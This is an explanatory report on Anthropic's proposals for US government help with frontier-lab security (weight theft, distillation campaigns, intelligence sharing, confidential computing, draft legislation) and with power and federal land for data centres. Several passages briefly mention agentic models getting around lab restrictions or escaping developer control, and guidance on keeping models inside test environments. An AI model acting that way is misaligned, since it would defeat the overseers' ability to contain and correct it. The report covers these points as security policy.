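# Anthropic's proposals for government help in securing AI labs and building their infrastructure

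## The threat of theft, and what Anthropic's leaders have said about it

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that trains large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and then founded Anthropic with six others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the handful of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Since March 2025, Anthropic has asked the US government to help protect these labs from foreign theft and to speed up the building of the power plants and data centres they need.

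Anthropic made most of its requests in two documents. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic (2025) sent a ten-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was gathering advice for a national AI Action Plan. In July 2025 the company published "Build AI in America", a report on how the US government could speed up the building of data centres and their power supply, partly on federal land. Anthropic bases its security requests on the claim that foreign states, above all China, want what frontier labs hold and may already be getting some of it through spying.

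### What a thief can take

The most obvious target is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces through an enormous amount of computation. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. A thief might break into the network of the lab or its cloud provider, hijack the account of an employee with access, or recruit the employee. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. But the weights do not contain the method that produced them, so a copy alone is not enough to build a better successor.

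Algorithmic secrets are a separate asset from the model weights. They are unpublished techniques that make training cheaper or its result better. Some are short enough for a departing employee to memorise or for someone to send in a chat message, so securing the weights does not protect them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025, Amodei estimated that better techniques cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold each year. A thief who learns them makes the same savings on every later model, but still has to find the chips to train one.

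In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers, which requires no break-in. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Outsiders who do it without permission need accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, including one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Any single question looks harmless, so Anthropic's staff look for near-identical prompts that arrive tens of thousands of times and all target one narrow skill.

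The distiller ends up with an imitation of the original model. The most valuable material to copy is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers, because a student model trained on that reasoning improves at many tasks beyond those sampled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the original's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

### One stolen model and the chip controls

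The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, on the reasoning that nobody can train a frontier model without very large numbers of them. Anthropic argued in the OSTP submission that the theft of a single frontier model "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". The argument is that a rival who steals a model's weights gets the product of computing on chips it could not buy. The controls make such theft more attractive because they leave the rival fewer other ways to get a frontier model.

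This holds best for the cost of training. A stolen model still needs chips to run, and many of them if it is to serve a whole economy or an army. Anthropic relied on this point elsewhere in the submission, when it urged the government to block sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip that is weaker for initial training but excels at generating text. A stolen model would also fall well behind within a year, since Amodei told the Council that spending on new models was growing about tenfold a year on top of the fourfold fall in costs. To undo much of the effect of the controls, a thief would have to steal repeatedly, or steal a model good enough to speed up the thief's own research. Anthropic did not estimate how much of a lead would be lost in a single theft.

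The submission also warned that if American labs moved abroad for electricity, their model weights would be stored in countries that might seize or copy them.

### What Amodei and Chhabra told Washington

Amodei spoke at the Council on 10 March 2025, four days after Anthropic filed the submission. Michael Froman, the Council's president, asked him for the submission's main elements, and Amodei named industrial espionage as the third of three security concerns, after chip controls and government testing of models. He said China was known for large-scale industrial espionage and that many algorithmic secrets were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said spies were certainly after these secrets and "may be succeeding". He called more US government help in defending companies "very important".

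He was sure about the attempts but not about whether they had succeeded, and he cited no incident. He also named no measures, although the submission had listed eight. His example was the theft of a few lines of code, while the submission focused on the theft of a whole model. A few lines of code are harder to guard than weights because the file is tiny and the researchers who use it have to be able to read it.

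Nine months later the emphasis had moved. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified on 2 December 2025 before a subcommittee of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, accused Chinese labs of using distillation to "freeload" on American work and make up for their shortage of chips. He then gave four recommendations:

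- keep strict controls on AI chips;
- tighten American and allied controls on chipmaking tools;
- close the loopholes that let Chinese companies reach chips and frontier models remotely;
- agree voluntary standards for trusted AI with allies.

None of these concerned the security of the labs. The point about remote access is relevant to distillation, since a company that cannot open an account has a harder time collecting a model's answers, but it would not stop a burglar or a bribed engineer. The hearing's subject, competition with China, may explain the omission. Chhabra asked senators to remember above all that access to chips and the tools to make them was the factor America could best control.

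### Which attackers Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic sets its own security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 that originally tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic first used the level called ASL-3 for the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had planned controls for this level that included sign-off by several people before anyone gains access to the weights, fake weights as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its premises for surveillance devices. In the May 2025 policy, Anthropic's test was whether the weights had strong protection against "non-state attackers".

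That same month the company narrowed the standard. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and it now excluded all state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders of any kind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which could happen more easily through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk.

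This came two months after Amodei warned about industrial espionage, and recruiting an employee is the classic way to carry it out. The two positions are compatible only because they concern different harms. ASL-3 is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an amateur building a biological weapon with Claude's help. A state copying Claude to catch up in AI is a different harm, and Anthropic's standard did not promise to stop a state that does this through an insider.

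In February 2026, explaining a complete rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards it had once foreseen "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the protection of model weights by levels. RAND had judged that SL5, the level that would stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions, was "currently not possible" and would likely need help from "the national security community".

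The current policy, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide list includes security at roughly SL4, one step lower, once models can automate AI research or help expert teams create new biological weapons. For automated research, a developer should be able to argue that even users "backed by top-tier states" could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Anthropic said it could not commit to this list on its own. The older policy was stricter on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

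Anthropic's public list of security goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, claims less than its OSTP submission might suggest. In the version of 19 October 2026, Anthropic hopes to remain highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future ones. In May 2026 the company doubted that air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to learn how much they would slow its researchers, and had put off the matching physical security in favour of other work.

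### Evidence of actual theft

Distillation is the best-documented loss. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

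In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven labs and said it had attributed them with high confidence. Its counts for five of the seven were these:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | A fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning, which Alibaba used to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | Moonshot passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges |
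| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | DeepSeek did the same with selected users of outside coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Zhipu ran captured reasoning back through Claude to clean it for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Xiaomi replayed its users' saved sessions through Claude |

The other two were SenseTime, which bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which had set up a reseller of American models behind a shell company. The totals cover different periods, so they are not a fair way to rank the labs, but the growth since February is clear. All seven campaigns went through Anthropic's public products, so better security for the model weights would not have stopped any of them.

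There is much less evidence that a state has taken weights or secrets. The closest public case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged in 2024 with copying confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. The files described chips and data-centre systems, not a trained model. In Chhabra's most dramatic example, Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group in September 2025 using Claude against about 30 other organisations, but the hackers had not stolen the model.

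Anthropic's known lapses of 2026 involved no foreign state either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. This gave them a route to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Nobody took weights. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip and closed it the same day. Earlier in the year, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company had exposed a draft announcement of the same model through a publishing system that made files public by default. If contractors could reach a restricted model for weeks without the company noticing, a patient intelligence service might do better, though this is an inference. The lack of reported state theft doesn't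 support either side very strongly, because a careful thief goes undetected and a lab that did detect one would have reasons to keep quiet.

### The sceptics' case and Anthropic's reply

Most of what the public knows about theft from Anthropic comes from Anthropic, which has money at stake. Distillation gives its competitors a cheap substitute for its product, and chip controls hold the same competitors back. Anthropic also cut off Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, and Chhabra later asked Washington to consider the same restriction for every American lab, which would have spread the cost to Anthropic's American rivals.

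The charge of distillation is also open to dispute because the technique is so common. In its coverage of the February accusation, Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". None of the three accused labs had responded when TechInformed published its report, so there is no competing account against which to check Anthropic's.

Anthropic's statements about DeepSeek are also in tension with each other. In March 2025 Amodei told the Council that DeepSeek's costs were "nothing unusual" and that its engineers could match American innovations. Eleven months later Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of DeepSeek and the other two labs depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The statements may differ because they concern different models. But the February count for DeepSeek was only about 150,000 exchanges, which is weak support for such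 a large claim, and the much larger numbers came later.

A broader suspicion is that Anthropic talks up danger for its own advantage. Froman put it to Amodei as the view of "a cynic" who thought the company's mission was "all marketing". Amodei replied that the company had spent years researching the inner workings of models, which had no commercial value at first, and had delayed the first Claude by about six months, arguably giving up an opportunity that ChatGPT then took. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. He was criticizing its stance on AI laws, not on theft. Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that the company stood for "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". Chhabra made the stronger argument that December, when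 he told senators that Anthropic had put national security ahead of near-term profit by banning Chinese-owned customers.

Turning away paying customers is good evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China, but weaker evidence that it has judged the threat correctly. OpenAI and Google share Anthropic's concern about distillation. OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025 and Google has published a tracker of it, though both have the same commercial reason as Anthropic to want it stopped.

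## The security measures Anthropic asked for

Anthropic made eight requests in the OSTP submission under the heading "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs". Most were for things a company cannot get by itself, such as secret intelligence and official standards, and the labs would still guard their own weights and methods. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic mentioned only classified channels to the intelligence agencies, faster security clearances and new security standards for AI infrastructure, presumably because it cared about those requests most.

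### Intelligence from the government

Anthropic first asked for classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the intelligence agencies, similar to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) of industries such as banking and electricity. An ISAC is usually a non-profit that the companies in one industry fund. A member that discovers an intrusion sends the centre the technical traces, such as the internet addresses the attacker used and the digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Analysts there remove the victim's name, compare the report with others and send it to every member. The members then search their own records for the same traces and block them. Because hackers reuse their tools, the first victim's report can protect the other members.

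Anthropic wanted the labs' version to carry reports of foreign actors misusing models as well as ordinary warnings about hackers. It could therefore help against distillation, since a reseller whose accounts one lab closes can open new ones at another. It would do little about an employee who leaves knowing a lab's methods. It also depends on companies being willing to report problems such as break-ins to their closest rivals. With so few frontier labs in the group, removing the victim's name would hardly hide who it was.

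Anthropic also asked for continued collaboration with the agencies, including those of the Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to monitor adversaries' capabilities. The labs would supply much of the expertise. For example, if an agency obtained an internal document from a foreign lab, an American engineer could judge whether it described a technique that came from an American company. This is one of the few ways to detect the theft of an algorithmic secret, which may leave no trace in logs. The engineer's judgment would often be uncertain, because good engineers reach the same ideas independently and American labs have a commercial interest in finding theft.

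Anthropic also asked the government to make foreign AI development a top priority for intelligence collection, both for early warning and to support the export controls. Agencies have limited analysts and sources and assign them by priority. A lab benefits only indirectly, for instance if an agency learns that a foreign service wants to steal the lab's weights and warns the lab. The agency may decide not to, because a warning can reveal how it found out.

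Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances, which lab employees need to read classified warnings. Investigators check an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which can take many months for the highest levels. The checks might also identify an employee whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail, though the only purpose Anthropic gave was "to aid collaboration". The checks would miss many of the people who know the algorithmic secrets, because clearances normally go to US citizens and many AI researchers are not citizens.

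### One warning, followed to the end

Suppose an agency intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss a way into a server's management controller, the small separate computer that lets technicians restart the machine remotely. The agency classifies its report to keep the hackers from learning that it is reading their messages. It sends the report over a classified network to a secure room, where the lab's head of security, who has a clearance, reads it. She recognises the controller as one the lab uses in its training cluster.

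The head of security cannot tell her engineers what she has read, because they have no clearance, so agencies attach a short unclassified version that the recipient may pass on. This version advises companies to cut off outside access to that make of controller and to look for logins at certain hours. The engineers move the controllers to a separate network that few employees can reach, change the passwords and search the old logs. If they find a suspicious login, she tells the agency, which then knows that the hackers have begun using the method and can warn other labs.

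This can go wrong at several points. If no employee has a clearance, nobody at the lab can read the full report. An unclassified version may be too vague to act on if it protects the source very well. The engineers may also find that only the manufacturer can repair the flaw, and the manufacturer may not know about it yet.

### Standards, contracts and a study

Two requests concern the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency whose technical standards are mostly voluntary for companies. Anthropic wanted NIST to write cyber and physical security standards specifically for training and inference clusters. In a training cluster, thousands of chips hold the model's weights and constantly exchange data, so inspecting every transfer would slow the work badly. Inference clusters hold complete copies of the weights in many buildings, some owned by cloud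 companies.

A standard could specify who may enter these buildings, how staff destroy old disks and how much data may leave the network per hour. Model weights make a very large file, so a tight limit on outgoing data would make stealing them slower and easier to notice. It would not prevent the theft of a few lines of code. Standards also take years to agree on, and the hardware may have changed by then.

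The other NIST request was for technical standards on confidential computing. Encryption ordinarily protects data on a disk or on its way between machines. To calculate with the data a computer has to decrypt them, and at that moment anyone who controls the machine can copy them from its memory. Confidential computing moves the protection into the chip:

1. The lab sends the weights to the machine in encrypted form and keeps the key.
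2. When the machine starts, the chip records exactly which software it has loaded and signs the record with a secret that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The lab's key server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. It releases the key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area. It keeps what it writes to memory encrypted or, in some AI chips, walls that memory off from everything else on the machine.

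The cloud company's administrators and any intruder who has taken over the operating system then see only encrypted data. The chip still does its arithmetic on decrypted numbers, because methods that calculate on encrypted ones are far too slow for large models.

Confidential computing lets the lab run Claude or a similar model in a building it does not fully trust. A common standard would let the lab check chips from different makers in the same way. But approved software can contain a mistake that leaks the weights, and an insider who controls the approved list can add a malicious program to it. Researchers have also extracted secrets from such hardware by tapping the wires between processor and memory. Nor does confidential computing protect against distillation.

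Anthropic's seventh request was for the government to create "meaningful incentives" to improve security through the conditions it sets when it buys AI. These conditions would apply only to companies that sell to the government. A lab could also harden the system it builds for federal customers but not its commercial ones, so a thief could still steal a copy of the weights from the commercial systems.

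The last request was for the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study security for "highly agentic models", which carry out long tasks by themselves. The study would examine what advanced requirements might become appropriate to keep these models secure and under control. Besides the risk of theft by outsiders, an agentic model might itself get around the lab's restrictions. The lab could use the findings to design its controls, but nobody would be required to act on them, and the models may advance faster than the study.

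### Classified computers for testing models

Anthropic also asked, under testing rather than lab security, that the government have the classified cloud and on-site computers "needed to conduct thorough evaluations of powerful AI models". Some of the test questions are themselves secret, so an official checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon cannot type the details into a commercial chatbot.

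The model therefore has to run on a classified system, which may mean putting a copy of its weights there. Testing a finished model takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train one, and Anthropic did not ask for classified computers for training. A weakness of the arrangement is that it can give somebody another copy of the weights to guard.

### What the government did

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, took up several of these ideas in altered form. It called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security to spread warnings about AI security among critical infrastructure sectors, making it broader than the channel between frontier labs and intelligence agencies that Anthropic had described. The plan also told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to help leading developers protect their work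 against hackers and insiders, and it prioritised intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. It ordered standards for high-security AI data centres, but for military and intelligence use. It gave no similar instruction on clearances for lab employees or on confidential computing.

Anthropic welcomed the Plan's "security coordination" on the day it came out but said little more about protecting labs. It listed four proposals on the government's own use of AI that matched its recommendations, but it listed none of the eight security requests. Its main security complaint was about the decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again.

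A year later the government was building channels for sharing information, but mostly for purposes other than securing AI labs. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about software vulnerabilities. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up a framework the same month for exchanging information with critical infrastructure companies. Both should help a power company defend itself against hackers who use AI, but they do less to help a lab protect its model weights.

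AI was not a critical infrastructure sector at the time. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered an August report that urged the government to make it one and put CISA in charge of protecting models and data centres. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools. As of November, CISA was not on the White House's AI task force, and *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who said the group could struggle without it.

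The legal basis for sharing was also uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies legal protection when they exchange information about threats with each other and with the government. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted that the law was close to expiring. If Congress let it lapse, a lab's lawyers would have a new reason to advise against sharing information about a break-in.

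Progress on the clearance request is hard to judge from outside because the government does not publish how many lab employees hold clearances. On standards, NIST proposed in August 2025 to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems, a wider subject than the training clusters Anthropic had in mind. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency led work on voluntary guidance for frontier developers (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance dealt mainly with keeping models inside their test environments, which is closer to the subject of the agentic-model study than to theft by a foreign state. In November the White House task force was still discussing standards for AI developers.

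That October the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned against overregulating AI and called for deeper collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). This was close to Anthropic's approach in March 2025, but the company had since changed its approach.

### From incentives to duties

Under the eight requests, only labs that wanted government contracts would have had to protect their weights. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers of advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights". He said they should also test their defences regularly and "should work with the government to defend against major threat actors". He argued that transparency laws were no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks to cybersecurity were real. His model for regulation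 was aviation, with stricter rules possible later if AI came to resemble nuclear materials.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework along with the essay. The Framework is a proposal for legislation, and under its security section large developers would have to:

- maintain a security program for the weights, the training and inference systems, partners' access and the development process, robust against both outsiders and insiders;
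- describe the program to the public in general terms, and to a government agency in detail when it asks;
- attack their own defences regularly as a test, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far they had repaired them.

The government would create channels for developers to report distillation to the agency and to each other. Outside evaluators and others with privileged access to a model would have to protect that access. A developer would have to report a theft of weights within 15 days.

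The Framework calls for protection against insiders, although Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own ASL-3 standard a year earlier. The two are compatible because the Framework sets no fixed level of protection. A program need only be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which the developer and the agency could interpret very differently.

Developers would have to test how well they protect algorithmic secrets, but the list of incidents they must report doesn't include the theft of those secrets. Anthropic proposed fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework or failing to report incidents, but not for weak security itself. A developer that honestly described a poor security program might therefore avoid a penalty, though one that lied about its security could face one.

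Part of the federal proposal was already law in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 covers how the company protects model weights. The federal proposal would add regular testing and an agency that can ask for details.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who called the bill a translation of the Framework's ideas into legislative language. Most coverage focused on how hard the bill would make it to block a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized the bill but thought it had "good provisions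 on AI company security protocols" and considered them an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill.

Those provisions would not let the government stop a lab for guarding its weights badly. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only over an imminent risk of great harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A lab with poor security would not meet that test until somebody was about to use a model stolen from it.

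The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Protecting weights was not one of them.

### Who can afford the duties

Security on this scale is expensive, and companies that already have it lose least when it becomes compulsory. Chen Yuli (2026) made this objection to the leaked bill as a whole in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a commentary from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Chen argued that companies already in the industry could adapt to the rules most cheaply, while a latecomer would have to spend heavily just to enter.

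Anthropic's answer is to exempt smaller companies. The Framework covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. By Chen's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI meet these thresholds. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it also praised the law's exemptions for startups, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens".

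This answers most of the objection. A company that spends a billion dollars a year on research can pay for guards and security engineers, and exempting it would give a foreign intelligence service an easier place to steal a frontier model. The 2025 requests favor incumbents more clearly, though they are not regulation. Classified warnings would go to frontier labs that had employees with security clearances, while a smaller competitor using the same vulnerable servers might have to wait for the unclassified version.

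The duties are least suited to developers that release their weights publicly. Meta has released models for anyone to download, and guarding the weights of such a model after release would serve no purpose. The Framework's security section has no separate rule for this case.

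## Power and federal land for AI training

The security argument for the energy proposals in Anthropic's OSTP submission was that American labs may build abroad, and take their model weights with them, if they cannot get enough electricity at home. Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI companies with cheap and plentiful power. Such a host could copy the models or threaten to disrupt the site. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said a country with divided loyalties could "just abscond with a datacenter" and declare itself on China's side. He did not object to building in allied countries.

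A host country that seized a data centre would get the chips as well as the models. But no lab has to accept an offer to host its data centre, and the US government can block the export of the chips. In the same submission, Anthropic asked that countries with a high risk of chip smuggling sign a security agreement before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. Even with more power in the United States, some copies of the model weights would still be abroad, because labs can answer foreign customers faster from data centres near them.

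### How much power Anthropic expected labs to need

In March 2025 Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts (GW) of power for the AI industry by 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Amodei told the Council that the whole American grid had added about 50 GW in 2024. The company expected that training a single frontier model would draw about 5 GW by 2027.

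Four months later, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) made a more modest forecast. It estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028, as a total rather than an addition. Anthropic now expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies each needing a 5 GW site, frontier training would take 20 to 25 GW. Anthropic did not explain why it had moved the 5 GW run back by a year.

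The total was in line with outside estimates. RAND had projected 117 GW for AI worldwide by 2028, and the United States accounts for almost half of the world's data centre power use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected American data centres of all kinds to use 74 to 132 GW that year. But a 2023 forecast had put the worldwide figure for AI at only 14 to 19 GW, so none of these numbers is very reliable.

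Anthropic's plan depends more on where labs need power than on how much they need in total. Labs train the largest models mostly inside single data centres, so they need a great deal of electricity in one place, while inference can run at many smaller sites.

Anthropic also pointed out that China added more than 400 GW of power capacity in 2024, about ten times the American figure. Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce far less electricity over a year than they would if they always ran at full capacity.

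### How federal land would speed up construction

The main obstacle, in Anthropic's account, was time. A frontier data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a company that wants to open one in 2028 needs its permits by 2026. State and local zoning can take years and often kills energy projects. New transmission lines have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, and a new power plant typically waits four to six years for a grid connection. Anthropic argued that the executive branch could shorten these delays under existing law:

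1. The Defense or Energy Department leases a site to a developer, preferably in the West, where the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has land nearby for power plants. The developer then needs no state or local zoning permit.
2. The project goes through federal environmental review instead, which the government can speed up. Officials begin with a general study of the effects of data centres before they pick any site, and they reuse old studies. BLM, for example, has already analysed solar farms on more than 30 million acres.
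3. The Energy Department approves the power lines in place of state regulators. Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005 lets the department build lines in partnership with private companies. State regulators have no jurisdiction over these lines because the Act does not waive the department's sovereign immunity.
4. Utilities cut the wait for a grid connection to two or three years. They could test applications in batches, auction places in the queue, or connect a data centre sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain.

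Section 1222 applies only where the Western Area Power Administration or the Southwestern Power Administration, both federal agencies, operates, though a later infrastructure law gives the Energy Department similar powers. Anthropic had in mind short transmission lines, a few dozen miles long and within one state.

Anthropic identified two emergency powers the government could use if utilities were still too slow. The Defense Production Act lets the president put orders that serve national defence ahead of other customers' orders. Anthropic argued that a grid connection is a service the Act can cover and that leadership in AI has military value. It proposed using the Act only where a frontier training site had no other way to get the connection it needed. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections when a sudden rise in demand creates an emergency.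 The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days, which would make it harder to finance a power plant that depended on it.

### One site from lease to operation

Anthropic's plan includes a timeline of targets, which the company said were not forecasts. In its example, the Energy Department has a suitable site in Nevada next to BLM land. Between July and December 2025, the department would choose the site, invite competing bids and select a developer. It would also look for a company to build the power line, while BLM leased land for solar farms. Officials would finish the general environmental study and any site-specific work by June 2026. Builders would then start on the data centre, solar farms, batteries and power line, and finish them all by early 2028.

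Neither a gas plant nor a geothermal plant would open until late 2028, and the date for gas doesn't include the wait for turbines. The data centre would therefore have to spend most of its first year running on solar power, batteries and whatever it could draw from the grid. Solar farms average about a quarter of their rated output, so supplying 5 GW around the clock would take about 20 GW of panels, which would cover more than 100,000 acres at typical densities.

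The schedule does not include the grid connection. Even at the faster pace Anthropic hoped for, an application filed in late 2025 might not succeed until late 2028.

### Who would own and guard the site

The government would own the land and lease it to the developer. Anthropic wrote of private companies choosing to build on federal land, which suggests that they would own what they built. But it did not specify who would own the building, the chips or the model weights, or whether the tenant would be a lab, a cloud company or a property developer. A property company could own the building, a cloud company the chips, and a lab the weights. Anthropic did not propose that the government own any of these.

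Anthropic also did not describe how anyone should guard the site or the weights, although in March it had cited the risk of theft as a reason to build in the United States. It set no rules for guards, staff checks or networks in the leased data centres and did not mention the NIST standards it had requested for training clusters. Its July warning about moving infrastructure abroad mentioned the loss of jobs and leadership but not the theft of models.

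The plan's one clear security measure concerns imported grid equipment. Chinese-made energy components have sometimes contained "backdoors", hidden access points that a hostile state could use to disrupt the power supply. Anthropic proposed cybersecurity requirements for such imports and suggested that the government could block products that failed them. These requirements would help keep the site running but would not prevent the theft of a model. A data centre on a military base would have the protection of a fence and armed guards but would still be vulnerable to hackers and to theft by its own staff.

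### Testing the forecast

Anthropic has since disclosed a figure that makes the forecast easier to check. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. backslashN (2026) noted on LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, that many of the models had used considerably less and that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

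A 5 GW site could do far more than that in 90 days. To estimate how much, multiply the site's power by the operations its chips perform each second per watt, by the share of that peak they reach in practice, and by the length of the run in seconds. Reasonable assumptions are:

- 10¹² operations per second for each watt, including the power for cooling, which is about right for Nvidia's chips of 2024 and 2025;
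- 40% of peak speed in practice;
- 7.8 million seconds, which is 90 days.

This gives 5 × 10⁹ × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 160 times the 10²⁶ that most of the 2026 models stayed under. The site would reach 10²⁶ in about 14 hours, and a 32 MW site would reach it in 90 days. If the assumptions are off by a factor of two, the 5 GW run would still use at least 80 times 10²⁶ operations.

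The forecast was about 2027 and 2028, so the comparison does not refute it. A reply to backslashN's post also pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But a lab that used 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would have to increase its training compute more than twelvefold in each of the next two years to need 5 GW in 2028. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress in its models to better algorithms, though he added that computing power remained an important basis for AI research, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

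The forecast of enormous sites looks more accurate than the forecast of enormous training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024 with about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that pace, the record would reach the equivalent of five million H100s around the end of 2027. A 5 GW site would hold about that many under the assumptions above.

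Labs can fill a 5 GW site with experiments and customer requests instead of one giant training run. Epoch found that demand for AI models' output seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so the industry may well need 50 GW in total. But companies can spread inference over many ordinary buildings. If no single training run needs 5 GW, the government has less reason to override state regulators or invoke the Defense Production Act for a few giant sites.

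### The sites the government has offered

The Energy Department has begun to turn some of its old nuclear sites over to data centres. One is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government enriched uranium during the Cold War. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), it asked for offers in November 2025 and chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus. The energy company NextEra will build and own the power supply, with 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The department expects more than $100 billion of private investment and completion in 2031.

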